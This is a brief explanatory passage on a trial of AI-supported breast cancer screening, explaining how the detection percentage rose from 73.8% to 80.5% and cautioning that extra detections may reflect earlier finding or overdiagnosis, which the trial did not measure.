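The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, for example 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55). AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that the next screening round would have found, perhaps at a later stage. Some may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and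 finding more of these (overdiagnosis) also raises the percentage. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.
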